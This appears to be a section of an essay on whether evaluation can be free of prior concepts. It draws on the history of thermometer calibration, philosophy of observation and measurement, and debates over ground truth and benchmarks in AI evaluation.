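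The company Axiom used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The proof used definitions from an AI-generated library, and Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the Lean statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false. But a successful proof can't reveal a mistake that makes a theorem weaker or easier to prove, as happened with the first Yang–Mills theorem.

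## Whether any grading is free of prior concepts

Lean can check a proof without a human rater, but people still have to choose the definitions. Every other kind of grader also depends on earlier decisions, such as who counts as an expert or what result a test should expect. The first people to build thermometers faced the same difficulty, because they had no trusted thermometer to check theirs against.

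### Testing thermometers without a thermometer

The marks on a mercury thermometer convert the length of a column of mercury into a temperature. Evenly spaced marks are right only if mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Checking this would require comparing the length with the true temperature, which takes a thermometer that is already correct.

The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the "problem of nomic measurement" in the book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the general form. Scientists want to know a quantity X that they can't observe, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, using a law:

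X = f(Y)

To test the law they would need to know both X and Y, but X is what they are trying to find out.

Scientists had to work to establish even the two ends of the temperature scale. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments gave readings for the boiling point of water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists found that steam at standard pressure gave a more reliable fixed point than boiling water.

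Thermometers that agree at both fixed points can still disagree in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

De Luc tested thermometer liquids by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature halfway between the two. Water froze at 0 and boiled at 80 on his scale, so the right reading was 40. Mercury gave 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But the method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer.

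### Regnault's comparisons

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked the easier question of whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. If they don't, that type can't be a reliable guide to the true temperature.

Mercury thermometers failed this test because the glass also expands, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled one with air at about 30% higher pressure than another, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

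Regnault was testing reliability, but a reliable instrument can still be wrong. Air might expand unevenly in the same way in every air thermometer, and as NYU points out, Regnault never established that it expands evenly. A thermometer filled with another gas read 317.7°C when the air thermometer read 320.7°C. If two types of thermometer each pass the test but disagree, the test can't show which is more accurate.

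Failing the test is stronger evidence. If two thermometers in the same bath read 360.5°C and 354°C, at least one must be wrong. That conclusion depends on what Chang calls the principle of single value, which is that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang says neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, although people find it hard to accept that anything violating it is real.

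The principle is reasonable for the temperature of a bath, but it may not hold for the safety of a chatbot's reply. An evaluator who counts all disagreement between raters as error assumes that the principle holds for safety too.

Regnault also used mercury thermometers, a kind of instrument he had discredited, to measure the air temperature in the thin tubes of his air thermometer. Chang defends this because the tubes held little air, so a small error there made little difference, and because mercury and air agreed well at low temperatures. A flawed standard can help test a better one if its flaws are too small to affect the result.

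### Improving a standard without a perfect one

Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct the standard.

One example concerns Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. A cold vessel would cool the mixture, so the vessel should start at the mixture's temperature, which was the thing Fahrenheit wanted to know. Chang suggests starting with a guess and repeating the experiment, each time setting the vessel to the last result. Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60°, and the vessel takes a tenth as much heat to warm by one degree as the fluids do:

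| Trial | Vessel at the start | Measured mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50° | 59.1° |
| 2 | 59.1° | 59.9° |
| 3 | 59.9° | 59.99° |

The results approach 60° even though the first guess was wrong. But repeating the experiment removes only the error that comes from the vessel. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the results will approach 62° instead.

Scientists need an instrument that works differently to find that kind of error. The French physicist Claude Pouillet found the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. All of them gave about −40°C. Any one of them could have been wrong, but they were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount for different reasons.

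William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. According to an old abstract, *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, Thomson and James Joule showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this definition in practice. This gave physicists a theoretical reason to trust the air thermometers they had already adopted.

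Chang doesn't describe this history as progress toward the truth. The NYU notes quote the argument that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", because nobody can compare a reading directly with the temperature itself. Scientists can judge only whether a new standard is better in ways they can check, such as consistency and precision.

### The philosophical arguments

Ancient Greek skeptics described a similar circle, now known as the problem of the criterion. To sort true beliefs from false ones, people need a good method. To know that the method is good, they need to check it against beliefs they already know to be true. In the 20th century the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm set out three responses: start from particular beliefs and use them to judge methods, start from a method and use it to judge beliefs, or give up on knowledge. Chisholm chose the first and admitted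 that this begs the question.

Evaluators do much the same when they trust the labels in a calibration set and use them to test a model grader. When they recheck a label because the grader disagrees with it, they are also using the method to question a particular belief.

Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that observation cannot break the circle, because no experience supplies knowledge that presupposes no other knowledge and can justify all the rest. He called the belief in such knowledge the "myth of the given". In one of his examples, John, a tie salesman, calls a tie green under new electric lights. A friend takes it outside, where it is plainly blue. John learns that color reports are trustworthy only in suitable light, which he could not have learned from a single glance at a tie. A color sensation may cause someone to say "green", but it becomes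 evidence only for people who know when such reports are reliable.

N. R. Hanson made a related argument in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), where he called observation "theory-laden". He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe, who believed the sun circles the Earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believed the opposite, watching the dawn together. The same light reaches their eyes, but Brahe sees the sun rise and Kepler sees the Earth turn toward it.

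In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn applied this idea to whole scientific communities. He described a psychology experiment in which people briefly saw playing cards, including impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At first they confidently mistook the impossible cards for ordinary ones. Kuhn argued that scientists trained in one tradition, or "paradigm", can miss anomalies in the same way, and that supporters of rival paradigms may lack a neutral standard for settling their disputes. But most people in the experiment noticed the odd cards when they had longer to look, so their expectations only delayed the right answer.

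It is easy to run these arguments together, but they bear on three separate claims:

1. Grading needs concepts.
2. Those concepts determine the verdicts.
3. Nobody can correct a conceptual framework from outside it.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

### Does grading need concepts?

Machine learning looks like a possible exception, because a model can find patterns that nobody described to it. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that people can build accurate models without any theory of the subject. They contrast this with a standard epidemic model, which divides people into those who can catch a disease, those who have it and those who can no longer catch it. Its builders need to know how infections spread, whereas a neural network's training procedure just adjusts numbers to reduce the error in the network's predictions.

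Termine and colleagues imagine a network called Netty that learns to predict signs of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Its developer then retrains it to find arthritis in knee scans, which requires new scans but no knowledge of knees. They call this kind of model-building "theory-indifferent". They accept that theory can still enter through the training data, which they call "theory-infection", and that scientists need theory to use the finished model.

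In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) replies that no use of machine learning in science is free of theory. Drawing on Sellars, Andrews argues that people can't generalize from observations unless they already have some way of deciding which observations are of the same kind. There is also a mathematical argument from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method generalizes better than any other on average if every possible learning problem is equally likely. A method that works must therefore suit the kinds of patterns that actually occur.

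The two sides disagree partly about where model-building begins. Termine and colleagues treat data preparation as an earlier job, usually done by other people, while Andrews counts it as part of the method, along with choosing the problem and the criteria for success. The theorems don't show that a developer needs medical theory, since a general assumption about images might be enough.

This dispute hardly matters for grading. Netty's prediction can be right or wrong only because someone has decided what counts as Alzheimer's disease and which patients have it. The same is true in law. In *Ground-truth is law*, Girard-Chanudet (2025) studies two AI projects in the French justice system and disputes the idea that formal concepts matter less once developers replace hand-written rules with machine learning.

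Evaluation without labels still depends on prior concepts. Even SAGE, the consistency test for model graders, assumes that a good grader won't prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A script that compares characters reflects someone's decision that only identical characters count as the same answer. All of these methods rely on prior concepts, but it doesn't follow that their verdicts are arbitrary.

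### Do concepts determine the verdicts?

Högberg and colleagues describe a case where changing the categories changed the score. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. They then grouped the same pixels into five broader classes, and a new model trained on those was right 92% of the time. Högberg and colleagues argue that neither ground truth is "the right one" until someone says what it is for. For example, people choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which differences in terrain matter.

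The second model isn't necessarily better at recognizing Martian terrain. Merging classes makes the task easier, because confusing two types of terrain in the same broad class no longer counts as a mistake. If the researchers had merged the first model's answers without retraining it, its accuracy could not have fallen. Mission planners might still prefer the 14 classes if one of the broad classes combines safe ground with ground where a rover could get stuck.

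The categories affect the score, but they don't determine what is in a given pixel. The logician Gottlob Frege made this point about the North Sea in 1884. People choose where to draw its boundary, but once they have drawn it, they can't choose its area. Realists argue that concepts in general work this way, determining what is being asked but not the answer.

Another example from Högberg and colleagues supports the realists. A catalog of craters on Mars counted an impact as "fresh" only if the site had been imaged both before and after it. They point out that some fresh craters were therefore probably labeled "not fresh". That criticism makes sense only if a crater's age doesn't depend on its label.

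They answer four objections to their view that every ground truth is a human construction:

- **Some datasets are simply the best representation of natural facts.** They reply that different choices along the way would have produced a different dataset.
- **Experts can act as oracles or as neutral sensors.** They reply that medical experts disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments.
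- **More data would solve the problem.** They reply that more data may improve a model, but people still have to choose what to collect and how to label it.
- **Documenting all these choices is too much work.** They reply that the work is necessary if people are to use a dataset for the right purposes.

The paper's reply to the first objection does not establish the claim in its title that a ground truth is "not an Objective Truth". Two maps of the same coast can both be accurate even though one shows depths and the other shows roads. The other replies are stronger, and so is the practical advice to build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results.

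Sometimes a concept does settle the verdict, as definitions did in the dispute on Humanity's Last Exam over whether oganesson is the rarest noble gas. A choice of theory can also change how evaluators interpret a set of correct and incorrect answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that most benchmarks average the results and so assume that every question is equally informative. Item response theory, which is common in educational testing, instead estimates an ability from this formula:

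chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ability − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Suppose a test has two questions with b = 0, the first with a = 2 and the second with a = 0.5. Model A gets only the first right, and model B only the second. Both have 50% accuracy, but the formula's best estimates of their abilities are about +0.86 for A and −0.86 for B, because the first question better separates strong models from weak ones. Evaluators can still test the formula by checking how well it predicts answers to new questions.

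In other cases, people are judged wrong under a concept they supplied themselves. Flipt's developers chose what "is not one of" should mean, and their code was wrong by that definition. The second claim therefore holds for the noble gas but not for Flipt's operator or the craters.

### Can anyone correct a framework from outside?

Donald Davidson doubted that people think in separate conceptual frameworks. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that if we couldn't translate anything another group said, we would have no reason to think they were speaking a language. If we can translate most of it, we must already share most of their beliefs, because we work out what people mean partly by assuming they are usually right about ordinary things. Any remaining disagreement is limited and is about facts or words.

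Davidson gives the example of two people watching a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, go by. One of them calls it a yawl, which has its rear mast in a slightly different place. The speaker may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may just use the word "yawl" differently. The dispute over oganesson is much like a difference in word use, and both sides could explain it to each other within their own framework.

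Davidson's argument counts against completely separate frameworks, but it doesn't imply that graders will agree. Two physicians may understand each other perfectly and still disagree about how many points a reply should lose for dangerous advice.

Even people who share most of their concepts need a check that doesn't assume what they are testing. *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics* (Riezler, 2014) explains this with two children on a seesaw. By the law of the lever, the seesaw balances when weight times distance from the middle is the same on both sides. A 30 kg child sitting 1 meter from the middle should balance a 20 kg child 1.5 meters from it, since both products are 30.

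To test the law of the lever, someone has to weigh the children. If the only scale available is a beam balance, the test is circular, because a beam balance gives correct weights only if the law is true. Philosophers call a term "theoretical" relative to a theory if every known way of measuring it presupposes that theory. A spring scale avoids this circularity because it relies on a law about springs instead. That law could also be wrong, but not because the law of the lever is wrong.

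Riezler argues that labels in language research can be theoretical terms in this sense. For instance, researchers building a test for patent search can treat two patents as relevant to each other if one cites the other. That works unless the search system also uses citations to rank patents, in which case it gets credit for following the rule that produced the labels. The search systems that re-ranked their results with Umbrela's grades and were then scored on those grades had the same problem.

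Expert labels can be circular in the same way. To distinguish what a sentence entails from what it presupposes, linguists negate the sentence and check whether the implication remains. "Anna stopped smoking" and "Anna didn't stop smoking" both suggest that she used to smoke, so her past smoking is a presupposition. If experts use this test to label sentences and then build it into their software, the software will score well. Riezler says that the high score shows only that the experts applied their knowledge consistently.

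He proposes three ways out:

- **Untrained raters:** Researchers have to explain the task in plain words, so they can't rely on knowledge that only experts share.
- **An outside task:** Researchers measure whether the software helps with something else. When one team judged programs that analyze grammar by how much they improved biomedical search, the programs ranked differently than on the usual test.
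- **Data people produced for their own purposes:** Translators produce translations because someone needs them, and not to test a theory of translation.

Riezler seems too optimistic in expecting untrained raters to remove the circularity. A researcher could explain the negation test to them in plain words, and they would then apply it without knowing its name. An outside task also needs a grader, so the biomedical search results still depend on someone's relevance labels. But those labels don't come from a theory of grammar, so they can reveal a mistake in such a theory.

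Agreement between checks is more convincing when they rely on different assumptions. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, uses this to argue against Chang that successful measurement tells us about a world independent of human interests. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random motion of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan's measurements of the charge on oil drops gave a similar value, though for him the same random motion was a source of error. Methods based on radiation and on the color of the sky gave similar values too.

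All these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so Isaac doesn't treat their agreement as proof that it does. But none of them assumes the number itself. Isaac concludes that the number reflects something in the world, even if scientists later change their theory of what it describes.

This argument doesn't apply directly to AI grading. It covers only measurements on a scale where distances have meaning, and Isaac explicitly excludes procedures that sort things into categories or rank them. Most AI grading does one of these, with verdicts such as "toxic", "correct" or "better than B". Model graders also often share errors, so their agreement is the kind of evidence Isaac describes only if they could have gone wrong in different ways.

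But correction from outside does happen. Högberg and colleagues cite a study of public MRI data in which undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. A model's performance fell by 47% when researchers applied it to newly collected scans. The researchers still needed a concept of a good result, but they no longer relied on the processing that had hidden the problem. The third claim is therefore true if "outside" means without any concepts, but not if it means with a different set of assumptions.

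### When a test redefines what it measures

Correction becomes harder if the test changes what people mean by the ability they are testing. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that AI benchmarks do this gradually. Researchers treat a high score as evidence of an ability, developers build systems to raise the score, and people begin to define the ability as whatever the benchmark detects. A system that scores well then has the ability by definition, and people stop looking for what is missing.

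Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to optimize it. Suppose developers train models on a multiple-choice reading test until they can pick the right option without understanding the text. Under Goodhart's law, researchers still know what reading comprehension is and can discover that the test no longer measures it. In Kalaitzidis's version, researchers come to use "reading comprehension" to mean doing well on such tests.

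Kalaitzidis's detailed example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that learn "autonomously" from the world. They suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task, and counting how many hours of language the system must hear to reach a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that these tests measure results and not how the system learns. A system that relied on extensive earlier training could appear to be learning from live feedback. He proposes interrupting the feedback during the test to see whether the system stops improving.

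That is a good test for a claim about how a system learns. It is less relevant if a developer claims only that the system learns new tasks as fast as a person, because then the evaluator should count attempts. Kalaitzidis's method also needs prior concepts, since an evaluator must first choose a theory of learning and work out what the theory requires. The method's advantage is that other people can see and dispute that choice.

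Kalaitzidis supports the account with conceptual argument and an audit of one proposal, but doesn't trace how a benchmark changed the meaning of an ability over time. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench and METR's reviews by maintainers suggest that researchers can use a benchmark without letting it redefine the ability it measures, because both organizations still distinguished good software from a passing score.

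Changing a definition can improve it. Physicists redefined temperature while they were learning to measure it. Kelvin's definition was better because it no longer depended on how mercury or air happens to expand, and physicists could still compare it with the older instruments. A new definition of reasoning or learning would need similar support from evidence other than the benchmark that inspired it.

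Kalaitzidis says it would count against his method if ordinary benchmarks predicted how systems behave in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests designed by his procedure. He proposes this comparison but doesn't carry it out.
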